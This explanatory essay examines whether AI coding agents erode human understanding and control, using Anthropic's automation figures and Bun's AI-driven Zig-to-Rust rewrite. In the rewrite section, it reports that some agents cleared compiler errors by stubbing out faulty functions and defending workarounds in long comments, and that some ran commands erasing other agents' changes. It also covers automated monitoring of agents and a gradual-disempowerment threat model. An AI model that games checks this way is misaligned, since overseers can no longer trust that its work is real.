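# When AI Does the Work: What Software Teams Show About Losing Understanding

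## The argument from code to other work

In 2026, AI systems began writing most of the new code at some leading software firms, and programmers began to report that they no longer understood all of their own programs. Some writers think this shows on a small scale what could happen when AI replaces human work in general. People would first stop doing the work, then stop understanding it, and finally lose control of it. Most of the evidence for this comes from programming, so whether it holds for all skilled work depends partly on what is happening in software and partly on how similar other work is to programming.

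### Programs and how people make them

Source code is the text in which programmers write instructions for a computer. In a phone app that splits a restaurant bill, for example, a few lines of code add the tip to the total and divide the sum by the number of diners. If three people share a bill of £10, they owe £3.33 each with a penny left over, and the programmer has to decide who pays it. Anyone who can read code can find the rule the programmer chose, but the reason for it may exist only in the programmer's memory, as part of what the computer scientist Peter Naur called the theory of a program.

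A codebase is all the source code of a program, or of a company's programs, with its history and tests. The history records each change, its date and its author. The tests, together called a test suite, automatically run the program and compare its output with an expected answer. One test for a bill-splitting app might enter a bill of £100, a 10% tip and four diners, and fail unless each share comes to £27.50. Programmers rerun the suite after each change to check that existing features still work, but it covers only the cases somebody thought to include. If no test uses a bill that doesn't divide evenly, a change can move the leftover penny from one diner to another and the suite will still pass.

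Code review closes some of that gap. Before a change joins the codebase, a colleague reads it and looks for faults that the tests miss, such as a crash when the user enters zero diners. As a side effect, at least two people know what changed.

A coding agent is an AI system that reads, writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little human input. If the app's owner asks it to let non-drinkers pay less, the agent finds the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests and corrects its code until they pass. The owner may see only the request and the finished feature. The length of task that AI can reliably complete alone has been doubling roughly every four months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In March 2024, the model Claude Opus 3 could manage tasks that take a person about four minutes.

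Vibe coding means having an AI write code and using the result without reading it. *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* (Willison, 2026) recommends it for personal tools, where a bug hurts only the owner, but calls it "grossly irresponsible" for software that other people rely on. The programmer Willison contrasts it with agentic engineering, in which a professional uses agents but applies a trained knowledge of security, maintenance and performance. By May 2026, the two had started to merge in his own work. As the agents became more reliable, he stopped reviewing every line they wrote, even in production software, and he says he feels guilty about it.

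### How much of the work has passed to AI

Some of the most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and the coding agent Claude Code. Its latest figure on code is in the prospectus in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with US regulators on 26 October ahead of its first public sale of shares. Montoro (2026) reports in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September and that each engineer contributed over 45 times the daily volume of 2024. Montoro adds that the company does not specify what counts as a contribution.

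That omission makes the 90% hard to interpret, because the share could differ depending on whether it counts lines, changes or finished features. Press coverage of an earlier report, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, had already disagreed about the share. The Next Web's headline gave 80%, while The Decoder's gave over 90%. A share of code also doesn't translate directly into a share of work. Some time before these figures appeared, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers whose AI wrote 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people produce "lots of very low value code" with little effort.

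Anthropic's estimate of AI's share of the work is lower for research than for typing code. In a September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company set out to measure how much of its AI research and development AI performs. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that, as of August, Claude led 26% of that work and collaborated with people on more than 90% of it. No part of the measured work ran without people.

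IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's internal records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI took part. A separate Claude model graded each task on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no role, to AL5, where AI needs no human at all. AI "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. By that measure, the share of work Claude led rose steeply, from less than 1% in February to 26% in July, although Anthropic's own product both gathered the evidence and graded the tasks. Roughly two thirds of the work falls in the middle of the scale, where people and AI share the task and people do more than supervise.

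Supervision itself has become largely automatic. Reuters reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Software screens every action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or at least 21,000 actions. A second system examines what agents have already done. IT之家 reports that it flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and roughly 50 of those go to a human reviewer.

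*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) provides a limited outside check. METR, an evaluation group, had extensive access to the company, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that AI capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the speed-up. This doubling does not contradict the 45-fold rise in code per engineer, because the two figures measure different things, but the gap between them is a good reason not to use code volume to measure how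 much human work has disappeared.

Anthropic is also an unusual employer. It makes the tool, and its engineers, as Willison (2026) notes, do not have to pay for their tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill customers. Its figures show how much work engineers can hand over to AI under favourable conditions, but they do not measure what the engineers still understand.

### Where the analogy comes from

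*Bun's Migration from Zig to Rust as a Potential Case Study*, posted on the discussion forum LessWrong between mid-May and mid-June 2026, discusses the step from writing less code to losing control. The post was prompted by Claude agents rewriting Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, in a different programming language. The author called the change "a good toy model of gradual disempowerment". A toy model is a deliberately small and simple case that shares the structure of a large one. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation, with no sudden takeover.

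The author describes how Bun's developers became less involved with their code in stages. At first they wrote it themselves and understood it line by line. Later they delegated much of the writing to agents, but they still knew the language and the program's hidden assumptions. After the rewrite, even their supervision became indirect, since tests, audits and other AI systems did most of the checking. Because many other programs depend on Bun, the author expects the effects of this choice to spread well beyond the team.

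The worry about disempowerment does not depend on the software failing, so good results from coding agents do not resolve it. The author treats the rewrite as a gamble, and thinks that a visible failure would embarrass the AI industry and make other companies more cautious about agents. Success would encourage those companies to follow the example, which would spread the pattern to more codebases and perhaps to other trades.

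Several readers rejected the comparison. One replied that the developers had gained power because they could now change software on a previously impossible scale, and that they had traded the skill of reading code for thinking at a higher level of abstraction. Another thought they were only continuing the old habit of pasting together code from the internet without really reading it. A third responded to the claim about gained power that "all gradual disempowerment is local empowerment", meaning that each team that delegates gets more done, and the loss becomes visible only when many teams have done the same. On this view, a survey of satisfied developers could not settle the question.

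### The premises and the conclusion

The LessWrong post gives the example and leaves most of the general reasoning unstated. In full, the argument runs as follows.

1. People who hand over a skilled task stop understanding it.
2. The loss matters, because they can no longer repair, judge or redirect the work.
3. Other work resembles code in the relevant ways.
4. People who do not understand a system lose control of it.

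Conclusion: replacing human work with AI costs people control.

The claim that delegation ends understanding rests on the idea that people learn a system by making it. A programmer who writes the bill splitter has to decide what to do with the odd penny, while one who asks an agent for the same app may never find out that there was a decision to make. An experienced person could forget what they once knew and a newcomer could fail to learn it at all, and both problems get worse as the volume of code grows. Willison points out that software development practices assumed a few hundred lines of code a day, and asks what else breaks when one person can produce 2,000. But agents may also help people learn. When Anthropic surveyed its own engineers and researchers, learning about the codebase was one of their most common uses of Claude.

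Ignorance alone is harmless in many settings, and most drivers could not explain how a gearbox works. It becomes a real loss if people need to understand the work in order to fix it when the agent cannot, judge its quality, or adapt it to a new purpose. Judgement may be the first of these abilities to suffer. A long history of changes, clear documentation and thorough tests used to be a sign that somebody had taken care over a project. Willison can now produce a project with all three in half an hour, and admits that he cannot tell from looking whether it is as good as one made with care, even when the project is his own. The obvious objection is that firms have always depended on software most of their staff never read, and that "barely anyone noticed" when the rewritten Bun went live inside Claude Code, according to Bun's own account, quoted by Willison.

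The argument uses programming only as an example, so it depends heavily on other work being similar in the ways that would make understanding fade and make its loss harmful. A person can delegate a whole programming task with a short instruction, use the result without understanding how it was produced, and receive it faster than anyone could read it. The same might be true of a tax return, a legal contract or a medical report. Competition could be another similarity. One of the LessWrong commenters argued that developers cannot take back the work of monitoring their programs while rival companies delegate theirs. Sceptics answer that code is exceptionally easy to check by machine, and that few other trades have anything like the million automatic checks in the suite that tested the new Bun.

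The last step, from not understanding a system to not controlling it, depends heavily on what control means. If it means choosing the goal, someone who has never seen a line of code can control a program by asking for what they want. If it also means noticing when the system departs from the goal and making a lasting correction, the person needs either some understanding or a trustworthy check that works without it. Critics of this step can point to company directors, who manage experts whose work they could not do themselves. They can also cite Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers roughly 400,000 Claude Code sessions. In those sessions, people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

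Each of these premises could fail on its own, with different consequences. If other work turns out to be unlike code, software firms would still have a problem, but it would be a poor guide to medicine or government. If people can keep control without understanding the work, they would end up ignorant but still in charge. That would be uncomfortable for anyone who has to answer for the results, but it would be far from disempowerment. If delegation erodes understanding only in people who never check the work or ask how it was done, changing working habits might solve the problem. Each premise could also be true to a greater or lesser degree. For example, engineers who understand half of what they once did, but can recover the rest in a week, have lost less than engineers who could not recover it at all.

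## The Bun rewrite and what it shows

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. It also installs the code libraries they need, runs their tests and packs their files together for release. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version without AI in a year, starting in April 2021, and its command-line tool now gets more than 22 million downloads a month. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and builds Claude Code on it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains how Claude translated the whole program into another programming language. Sumner wrote it as an employee of Anthropic, which sells Claude, but his account is detailed and covers the false starts and bugs as well as the speed.

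### The reason for the rewrite

A running program borrows memory from the computer and must return each piece exactly once. A program that fails to return memory gradually uses up the computer's supply, which programmers call a leak. One that keeps using a piece after returning it, or returns it twice, can crash or give an attacker a way in. JavaScript manages memory automatically, whereas Zig, the language Sumner originally chose for Bun, leaves it to the programmer. Bun has to combine the two systems, and its team kept making mistakes where they meet. Sumner lists thirteen bugs that the team fixed in version 1.3.14, nearly all of this kind, and calls the list a small sample.

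Rust leaves much of the work of managing memory to the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory, frees that memory automatically, and rejects code that would use it afterwards. Sumner thinks translating the code by hand would have taken three engineers who knew the codebase about a year, with no fixes or new features in the meantime. He writes that the team would never have done that and would have kept fixing memory bugs one at a time.

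### Eleven days in May

Before any agent wrote code, Sumner decided to have the agents translate all of Bun at once, because a piecemeal port needs temporary code to connect the old code to the new. He also decided that they would translate it mechanically, keeping the structure of the Zig code and leaving improvements until after the release.

He then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote up the conversation as a porting guide. Gergely describes the guide in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* as a 600-line file that makes sense to someone expert in Rust. One rule banned several popular Rust libraries that handle many tasks at once, because Bun already had its own way of doing this. Another required agents to leave a note when they rearranged the original code so that it would compile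 in Rust.

The guide also needed a separate reference on lifetimes. A lifetime is the part of a program's run during which a piece of memory is safe to use. Rust programmers often have to declare lifetimes, but the Zig code had no such declarations, so lifetimes had to be worked out from how the functions called each other or from what the people who wrote them knew. Sumner had agents read every field of every data structure, trace how the program used it and propose a lifetime. Two more agents looked for flaws in each proposal, and the results went into a table for later agents to consult. Sumner also read over this material himself. This preparation put part of what a programmer had to know about Bun in writing before the translation began.

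Sumner then tried the process on three of the 1,448 Zig files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust, two reviewing agents compared it with the original and the guide, and a fourth applied their corrections. When Sumner extended this to every file, it went wrong within about two minutes. The agents were sharing one working copy of the codebase, and some ran commands that set aside or erased others' unfinished changes. Sumner had Claude forbid those commands and split the work across four copies with 16 agents each. The 64 agents wrote up to about 1,300 lines a minute, but none of the code worked at that stage.

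The reviewers worked in separate sessions from the writer, without access to its reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. Sumner explains this setup by saying that an agent, like a human programmer, is biased towards getting its own code accepted. In one case, the new code passed a piece of memory to a library that would close it a moment later, but then released the memory immediately. The library would have used memory that no longer belonged to it and released it a second time. The code looked plausible and the compiler had accepted it, but a reviewer caught the error.

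The agents then faced about 16,000 compiler errors. Some got rid of errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, and some wrote long comments to defend their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and both habits stopped within a few hours.

The last stage was getting the test suite to pass. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they test Bun from the outside and work no matter what language Bun itself is written in. On one version of Linux, the suite contains 60,624 tests that make nearly 1.4 million checks. Over two days, agents cut the number of failing test files from 972 to 23. On 14 May the suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, with no tests skipped or deleted, and Sumner merged the Rust code into the main codebase.

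The rewrite took 11 days and used about 50 automated workflows, each a loop that gave agents tasks, collected reviews and applied fixes. It cost about $165,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers. Gergely points out that Anthropic's own cost was lower, since it sells tokens at a profit.

### What Sumner did himself

When the agents produced bad code, Sumner's policy was to fix the process that produced it and let the agents fix the code. For most of the 11 days, he watched the workflows, read their output for mistakes and had Claude change the instructions. Before merging, he confirmed that the tests were really running and tried several commands on his own machine.

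His review was closer to an audit than to ordinary code review. He checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences between the Zig and the Rust and enforcing the guide. He also read "a lot of the code" with the two versions side by side, but not every line of the change, which added more than a million lines.

His part still depended on knowing Bun well. He could judge the guide and the lifetimes because he had written the original, and he preferred an all-at-once port because he had once translated a similar tool by hand. Gergely's first condition for repeating the rewrite is a motivated engineer who knows the codebase very well. He also lists an extremely robust test suite and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing the outcome. The rewrite is therefore good evidence of what agents can do for someone who already understands the program, but much weaker evidence about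 a team that has never written the code it manages.

### Whether the code exploded in size

The LessWrong post treats the size of the new codebase as an early warning. By its figures, the code grew by some two thirds, from about 600,000 lines of Zig to over 1 million lines of Rust. Since Rust usually needs fewer lines than Zig for the same job, the post blames Claude for an "explosion of complexity".

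A more careful count, which separates code from blank lines and comments (notes for human readers that the computer ignores), gives a smaller increase. The figures come from a reader of the site Hacker News, and cracauer@ reposted them in *AI and Rust triggers* on a forum for the FreeBSD operating system.

| Type of line | Zig | Rust | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 574,563 | 732,281 | +27% |
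| Comments | 59,118 | 116,293 | +97% |
| Blank | 77,431 | 80,639 | +4% |
| Total | 711,112 | 929,213 | +31% |

The LessWrong figures appear to mix two kinds of count. The 600,000 is close to the Zig total for code alone. The million matches the 1,009,272 lines the merge added, which include comments, blank lines and any accompanying documents. Counted the same way in both versions, the code grew by 27%. Sumner's count of the Zig is lower, at 535,496 lines without comments, which would put the rise at 37%.

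Even 27% needs explaining if Rust is the more compact language. Much of it is probably there because the agents translated mechanically, keeping Zig's way of doing things where a Rust programmer would have written something shorter. The notes required by the guide must account for some of the extra comments. The number of lines is also only a rough measure of complexity, since a function that does the same steps in the same order over a few more lines is not much harder to follow.

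The other alarming number was the roughly 13,000 uses of "unsafe" in the Rust code. Programmers use this word to mark code that the compiler can't prove safe, such as code that accesses memory through a raw address. The LessWrong author compared this with 73 uses in uv, a Python tool with a partly similar job. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen took the number as a sign that the rewrite had not delivered the memory safety meant to justify it.

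The unsafe label marks risky operations that were also in the Zig code, where nothing marked them, as the LessWrong author accepts. It doesn't mean that Bun contains 13,000 bugs or that it became more dangerous. Sumner reports that unsafe blocks cover about 27,000 of roughly 780,000 lines, and that 78% of the blocks are a single line that either handles a memory address from C++ or calls a library written in C. Bun can't avoid these because it is built around a JavaScript engine written in C++, whereas uv has no JavaScript engine.

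The unsafe blocks do limit what the compiler can guarantee, since a mistake in one can corrupt memory that the rest of the program relies on. In the count on the FreeBSD forum, 736 files contained at least one unsafe block, about half of the Rust files. Someone auditing the blocks would have a list of places to look, which Zig never provided, but the list would be long.

### Whether the team can still read it

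The LessWrong author had no direct evidence of what Bun's developers understood, and inferred it from how indirect the supervision was and how quickly the rewrite was done, in six days according to the author and 11 according to Sumner. The author also cites Sumner's statement that the team had stopped typing code themselves before Anthropic bought Bun. If that is right, any loss of understanding began while Bun was still written in Zig, and the change of language only added to it.

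Sumner answers that he designed the translation to preserve what the team knew. He prints one function in both languages to show how closely the versions match. The conditions come in the same order, and even the comment about a TypeScript quirk is the same. He argues that anyone who understands the Zig understands the Rust, and says that to him and the team the new codebase "feels very similar" to the old one.

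This is a reasonable defence, but it only applies to people who understood the Zig code. The resemblance doesn't help a new engineer, and a developer who had been delegating for months may have known the later parts of the Zig code only slightly. The defence is also Sumner's own impression, and he reports no test of what his colleagues could explain or repair without Claude.

The bugs that the rewrite introduced show a further weakness of relying on knowledge of the old code. Sumner counts 19 known regressions, or things that worked before the port and broke after it, and says the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. In one case, the Zig code updated a list inside an assertion, which is a check that something is true. Zig runs the code inside the check in every version of the program. Rust removes the equivalent line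 from the version that users receive, so the update never happened and a feature that refreshes web pages during development stopped working in some projects. The developers' test version kept the line and worked normally. Someone who relied on their knowledge of the Zig to read the Rust would have found this line familiar and had no reason to question it.

Another regression came from unfinished work. Bun stores long file names in blocks of memory, and the agent that translated this part set the block size to 64 as a placeholder for the original 2,048. It left a comment saying that the right number would come in a later phase, but nobody made the change before the merge, even though the comment was there to read. The limit on stored names fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded it and crashed.

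Prisma, a database company that runs its customers' programs on Bun, had been fixing memory leaks in the Zig code, and its engineers found the Rust version easier to contribute to. Prisma adds that the translated code still needs review, and that the parts that don't follow normal Rust style need reworking in pieces "small enough for a human to reason about". This is one company's experience, described by an engineer who has long worked with Rust, but it counts against the idea that the translation made Bun unreadable.

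### Kelley's objection to the tests

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, attacked the case for merging code that no person had fully read. *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026) starts from Sumner's own list of bugs. The test suite had failed to catch those bugs in the Zig code, so Kelley asks why anyone should trust it to catch the bugs in a million new lines. Agents did review every change, but his question still applies because the tests were the main check that did not depend on Claude's judgement.

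The usual reply is that the suite normally has to show that Bun works correctly, but during the port it had the easier task of showing that the Rust behaved like the Zig. An old bug that appears in both versions is not a translation error. The port did carry over at least one, an error in the file-name storage that became reachable when the limit shrank. The old version and its tests served as a test oracle, which is any reliable way to tell whether an output is right, and "right" here meant "the same as before".

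Willison (2026) made a similar point in calling the suite a conformance suite, a set of tests that any version of a program must pass, whatever programming language it is written in. He also quotes Paul Dix, who expects people to dismiss the rewrite as simple because the agents had an oracle to compare against. Dix thinks this undersells the rewrite, since anyone who can build such a check and give proper direction can have AI produce very complex software.

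The reply answers part of Kelley's objection. A test suite can only confirm that two versions behave alike in the cases it contains, and nearly 1.4 million checks missed the 19 regressions. The memory bugs that prompted the rewrite are even harder to catch with tests. Many appear only when events happen in an unusual order, so a suite that missed them in Zig could easily miss similar ones in Rust. Protection against those bugs comes mainly from the Rust compiler and is weakest in the unsafe blocks. Kelley is right that the tests alone did not justify the merge. Sumner's case is stronger with the compiler and the reviewing agents included, because each can catch mistakes that the tests miss.

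Bun's team later seemed to agree that a large test suite has limits. In October they added a tool that checks programs for mismatched types of data, such as text where a number should be. It was again translated from an existing program, and it passed all 51,210 of the original's conformance tests. Sumner (2026), in *Bun v1.4.3*, writes that such tests are not enough for something so complex. The team therefore took 72 popular open-source projects, deliberately broke their settings, and compared the error messages from the new tool and the original. Every message had to match in file, line, column and error code. This still tests whether the two tools behave the same, but it covers messy situations that the suite's writers had not planned for.

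Kelley also disputes how much credit the rewrite deserves for Bun's improvements. Sumner reports that the new version is 2% to 5% faster because the compiler can optimise across languages, but Kelley says Zig had always supported this. Sumner writes that the team was already fuzzing the Zig version, which means feeding it random input to find crashes, but Kelley says the team told him on calls that they weren't fuzzing anything. The two partly agree about why the finished program is smaller. Sumner concedes that the first reduction was largely due to earlier overuse of one Zig feature, and that later savings came from separate work. Kelley isn't neutral, since relations between the two projects had broken down, but he admits that Sumner succeeded and that he hadn't expected the technology to be capable of the rewrite.

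### From the merge to December 2026

Two days after the merge, the team fixed 36 security weaknesses in different parts of Bun, according to the change digest *Security hardening and resolver cleanup* (2026). It is unclear how many came from the translation and how many from the old Zig code. A later digest, *Security hardening and crash fixes land* (2026), lists fixes for two rare crashes on Linux. Sumner reports that by July the team had completed 11 rounds of security review with another Claude tool and was fuzzing all the parts of Bun that read files and other input. He says 100 billion fuzzing runs had led to about 15 fixes, which people reviewed.

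Claude Code switched to the Rust version on 17 June, two months before that version's official release. Willison checked this by searching the program installed on his own computer, and found the names of 563 Rust files. Prisma also put a preview of the Rust version into production, after testing it against two failures it kept having with the Zig version. One was a memory leak when a program read the same stored file repeatedly. The Zig version passed 900 megabytes after about 96 reads, while the Rust version stayed near 118 megabytes over 4,096 reads. The other failure left programs waiting forever for a database after a pause, and in Prisma's tests the Rust version recovered. Prisma does not claim that all such faults are gone.

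The official release, version 1.4, came out late, on 20 August, more than three months after the last Zig release. Piirainen, a developer who had moved all his work to Bun, collected the team's announcements, which had promised it for 7 July and then for a series of later dates. In *Bun 1.4*, Jarred, Ciro and colleagues (2026) report over 2,900 fixed issues and 1,517 more passing tests from the suite of Node.js, Bun's older rival. Their post covers everything since version 1.3.0, so some of that progress dates from before the rewrite.

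Updates followed quickly. Version 1.4.1 fixed 202 issues, including an insecure way of checking the identity of websites. According to Bun's release notes, the old behaviour matched part of Node.js, so it does not look like a translation error. Version 1.4.3 fixed another 166 issues on 10 October. That month, a serious flaw in software for unpacking compressed data affected Bun. The Hacker News' *Brotli Decoder Flaw Behind Node.js RCE Also Affects Bun, Python and Other* (2026) reports that it also affected Node.js, some Python packages and other programs. All of them relied on the same decoder, so the flaw is weak evidence about the rewrite.

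Other companies have kept using the new version. Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks for other firms' software, used to run its customers' code on Bun and its own on Node.js. In October it moved both to Bun 1.4.4, according to Allam's announcement, *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier* (2026). By 26 November the latest release was 1.4.5, the version in The Stack Sentinel's *Bun vs Node.js benchmark* (2026). More than six months after the merge, Bun is widely used and its team is still improving it, so the visible failure that the LessWrong author considered possible has not happened.

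The author had also said that the easiest sign of failure to spot would be a codebase that keeps growing at an unreasonable and accelerating rate. Sumner's July figure of roughly 780,000 lines shows no such growth in the first two months. Since the count on the FreeBSD forum, the codebase had grown by about 7% if his figure excludes comments and blank lines, or shrunk by 16% if it includes them. The finished program did get bigger over the summer, with the Linux version going from 70 megabytes in the July preview to 77 in the August release, but it was still smaller than the last Zig version, which was 88.5.

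The July figure is now too old to settle the question. Bun has since gained the type checker, and version 1.4.4 added a tool that tidies code layout, which TypeScript.fm's *Prettier in Bun, Deno's Spiritual Successor, and Extraction Models Are A Thing* (2026) describes as a port of the existing program Prettier. These additions have almost certainly made the source code larger, but a program that does more usually needs more code. The LessWrong author was worried about code growing until even the agents can't manage it, and the steady run of fixes suggests that they still can.

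The change in who does the work affects human understanding more directly. In the month before the August release, Piirainen counted 15,800 changes to the codebase by an automated account called robobun and 790 by Sumner. More than 5,000 proposed changes were waiting for a decision, compared with 441 for React, another widely used JavaScript project. Piirainen quotes Sumner as saying that six months earlier most proposals had come from people prompting Claude, and most now came from "Claude prompting Claude".

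Sumner argues that the Rust is readable because it mirrors the Zig. That resemblance was bound to fade, since he always planned to rework the translation into more natural Rust. The team started splitting up one large piece of it two days after the merge. Each such change, and each new feature, adds code with no Zig original for anyone to remember. The people who directed the port in May had learned Bun largely by writing it, and anyone who joins the team now will have to learn it some other way.

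## What it means to understand a program, and whether understanding can be rebuilt

The people who argued about Bun all used the word "understand", but none of them defined it. Sumner meant that the new code felt familiar to people who had known the old code. The LessWrong author meant something closer to having written every line. Most writers on the question start from *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), in which the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main thing programmers produce is knowledge in their own minds, and that the code is secondary.

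### The theory of a program

Naur started from the fact that programs have to change, because people want more from a program once they use it and the world it deals with changes too. If programming were only producing text, these changes would be cheap, because text is easy to edit. Naur had seen enough expensive changes to doubt that programming was only that. He called what programmers know about a program its "theory", and described three things that a programmer who has it can do.

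The programmer can explain how the program relates to the world. They know which real-world fact each piece of code deals with and which facts the program ignores. In the bill-splitting app, they know the rule for the leftover penny exists because the restaurant has to receive the whole bill.

Programmers who understand a program can also justify its code. For example, the person who entered the bill may pay the odd penny because they are holding the phone and can see what happened. Naur adds that such reasons always depend in the end on the programmer's own judgement, since even someone who follows a design rule had to decide that the rule applied.

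Finally, they can respond well when asked for a change. Naur thought this depended on noticing how the request resembles something the program already does. Suppose the app lets a couple who pay together count as two shares, and the owner now wants children to pay half. A programmer with the theory sees that a child can count as half a share and changes almost nothing. Someone without it might write a separate feature for children, with its own arithmetic and its own way of handling leftover pennies. Both versions could pass the same tests, but the separate feature would make later changes harder.

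Naur's main evidence comes from a compiler written by a group he calls A. Another group, B, needed a compiler for a slightly extended version of the same language on a different computer, and decided to build on A's work. B had the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and a contract for personal advice from A. Yet several of B's most important plans for the extensions ignored facilities that the compiler already had and the documentation discussed at length. B proposed instead to add patches that would have destroyed the simplicity of the design. When A's members reviewed the plans, they saw this at once and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure.

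With this help, B got the compiler it wanted. Other programmers in B's organisation later took it over without advice from A. About ten years on, a member of A found that the compiler's original structure was still visible, but that a mass of shapeless additions had made it useless.

His other example is a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. The producer's fault-finders had worked on it full time for years. They relied almost entirely on the annotated code and what they already knew, and couldn't think of any extra documentation that would help. The programmers who ran the system at particular sites had documentation and full guidance, but they regularly got stuck on problems that the fault-finders solved easily.

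Naur either saw these two cases himself or heard about them from people who were there, and he doesn't count the handovers that went well. The anecdotes are good evidence that a skilled and willing team can have thorough documentation and still miss the point of a design, but weaker evidence that such a team could never have learned it alone. Group A corrected group B while B was still planning, so nobody found out what B would have learned from its own mistakes. Naur also doesn't say how much time the later programmers had, and a rushed team can spoil a structure even if it understands it.

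### Knowing how and knowing that

Naur took his idea of a theory from the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle separates knowing that something is true from knowing how to do something. One of his examples is a boy learning chess. If the boy can recite the rules but can't make the moves, nobody would say he knows how to play. If he picked up the game by watching, makes legal moves and protests when his opponent doesn't, he knows how to play, even if he can't state the rules.

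Ryle argued against the idea that acting intelligently means first consulting a rule and then obeying it. A person still has to pick the relevant rule out of thousands and see how it applies to the case at hand, and people can do this well or badly. A soldier can accept every principle of the military theorist Clausewitz and still be a poor general. If choosing and applying rules well required a further rule, somebody would have to choose and apply that rule too, and so on forever.

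Ryle holds that having a theory includes being ready to use it. Someone who has mastered Euclid's geometry can recite the theorems and also use them to solve new problems, answer objections and work out the size of a field. Ryle compares someone building a theory to a farmer who digs and rolls a path so that he can later stroll along it. Explaining the theory to someone else is only one way of using it.

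Naur applied Ryle's idea to programs. On his account, people see that a child is like half a share much as they recognise a face or a tune, without being able to list their criteria. He concluded that no documentation could contain the whole theory of a program. Ryle's argument supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show that a person can't acquire the theory with the help of documentation and code. The boy in Ryle's example learns chess by noticing which of his moves the other players reject, and someone learning a program can similarly notice which of their changes fail the tests and which ones users reject.

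### Documentation, coding skill and daily use

Naur's examples separate understanding a program from three things that people easily confuse with it. Group B had the documentation and knew how to write code, since it could build a compiler. The programmers at the industrial sites could operate the monitoring system, which requires knowing its controls and normal behaviour but not the reasons for its design.

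A program can work for years without anyone understanding it. Naur calls a program alive while a team that has its theory controls the changes to it, and dead once that team dissolves. A dead program may still run and produce useful results. Its death becomes visible only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. By this standard, Bun's reliable service since May reveals little about what its developers understand. The steady flow of fixes would be better evidence if people were making most of them.

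Naur thought a program stays alive only if new programmers work closely with people who already have its theory. He compared this to learning a musical instrument, where the student has to play under a teacher's guidance. By the same reasoning, a team that hands code review to agents may lose a way for new programmers to learn the program's theory from their colleagues, as well as a check on quality.

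Naur attributes the theory to a team, and hardly anyone knows all of a large system. Understanding is partial when one person knows some of the system, distributed when every part has someone who knows it, and absent when some part has no one. An engineer with partial understanding can work safely in a team with distributed understanding if they know whom to ask, but asking doesn't help with a part that nobody knows.

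### Cognitive, technical and intent debt

Programmers have recently begun to describe a shortage of understanding as a debt. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) traces the metaphor to 1992, when Ward Cunningham compared shipping immature code to borrowing. A team that takes on technical debt, as programmers call it, gains time now but risks slowing almost to a standstill later.

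*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) adds two further kinds of debt. Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, taught a course in which student teams built software products over a semester. In week eight, one team found that simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code. When Storey talked to them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together, and they hadn't written the reasons down.

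| Debt | Where it is | What has gone wrong | Likely sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | In the code | Shortcuts have made the program harder to change | Each change costs more than the last |
| Cognitive | In people | The team's shared understanding has worn away | A change has effects that its author did not expect |
| Intent | In documents, tests and other records | Goals, limits and reasons are missing or out of date | The program drifts away from what its owners think it does |

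Each kind can lead to the others. When a team never records the purpose of a feature, the code is harder to understand. People who don't understand the code change it badly, which makes it harder still to understand. Naur's compiler shows that a team can also have one kind without much of another. Its documentation was thorough, so there was little intent debt, yet B's plans showed that B had missed the main ideas of the design. Those plans would have become technical debt if A had not stepped in.

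Writers disagree about what cognitive debt means. Some use the term for a decline in one person's mental engagement or skill, while Storey applies it to teams. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026), a later paper about a tool for guided tours of a codebase, describes a state in which nobody can confidently explain how a system works or predict the effect of a change. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a review of 76 blog posts and other informal sources, describes a gap between what a system does and what its developers understand about it.

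A useful definition of cognitive debt is the gap between the understanding a person or team has of a system and the understanding their work requires. The review's description is less useful because, taken literally, it would put every large system deep in debt, since nobody understands everything such a system does. Under the definition used here, a team that never touches the bill splitter's currency converter has no debt for failing to understand it, at least until the converter breaks.

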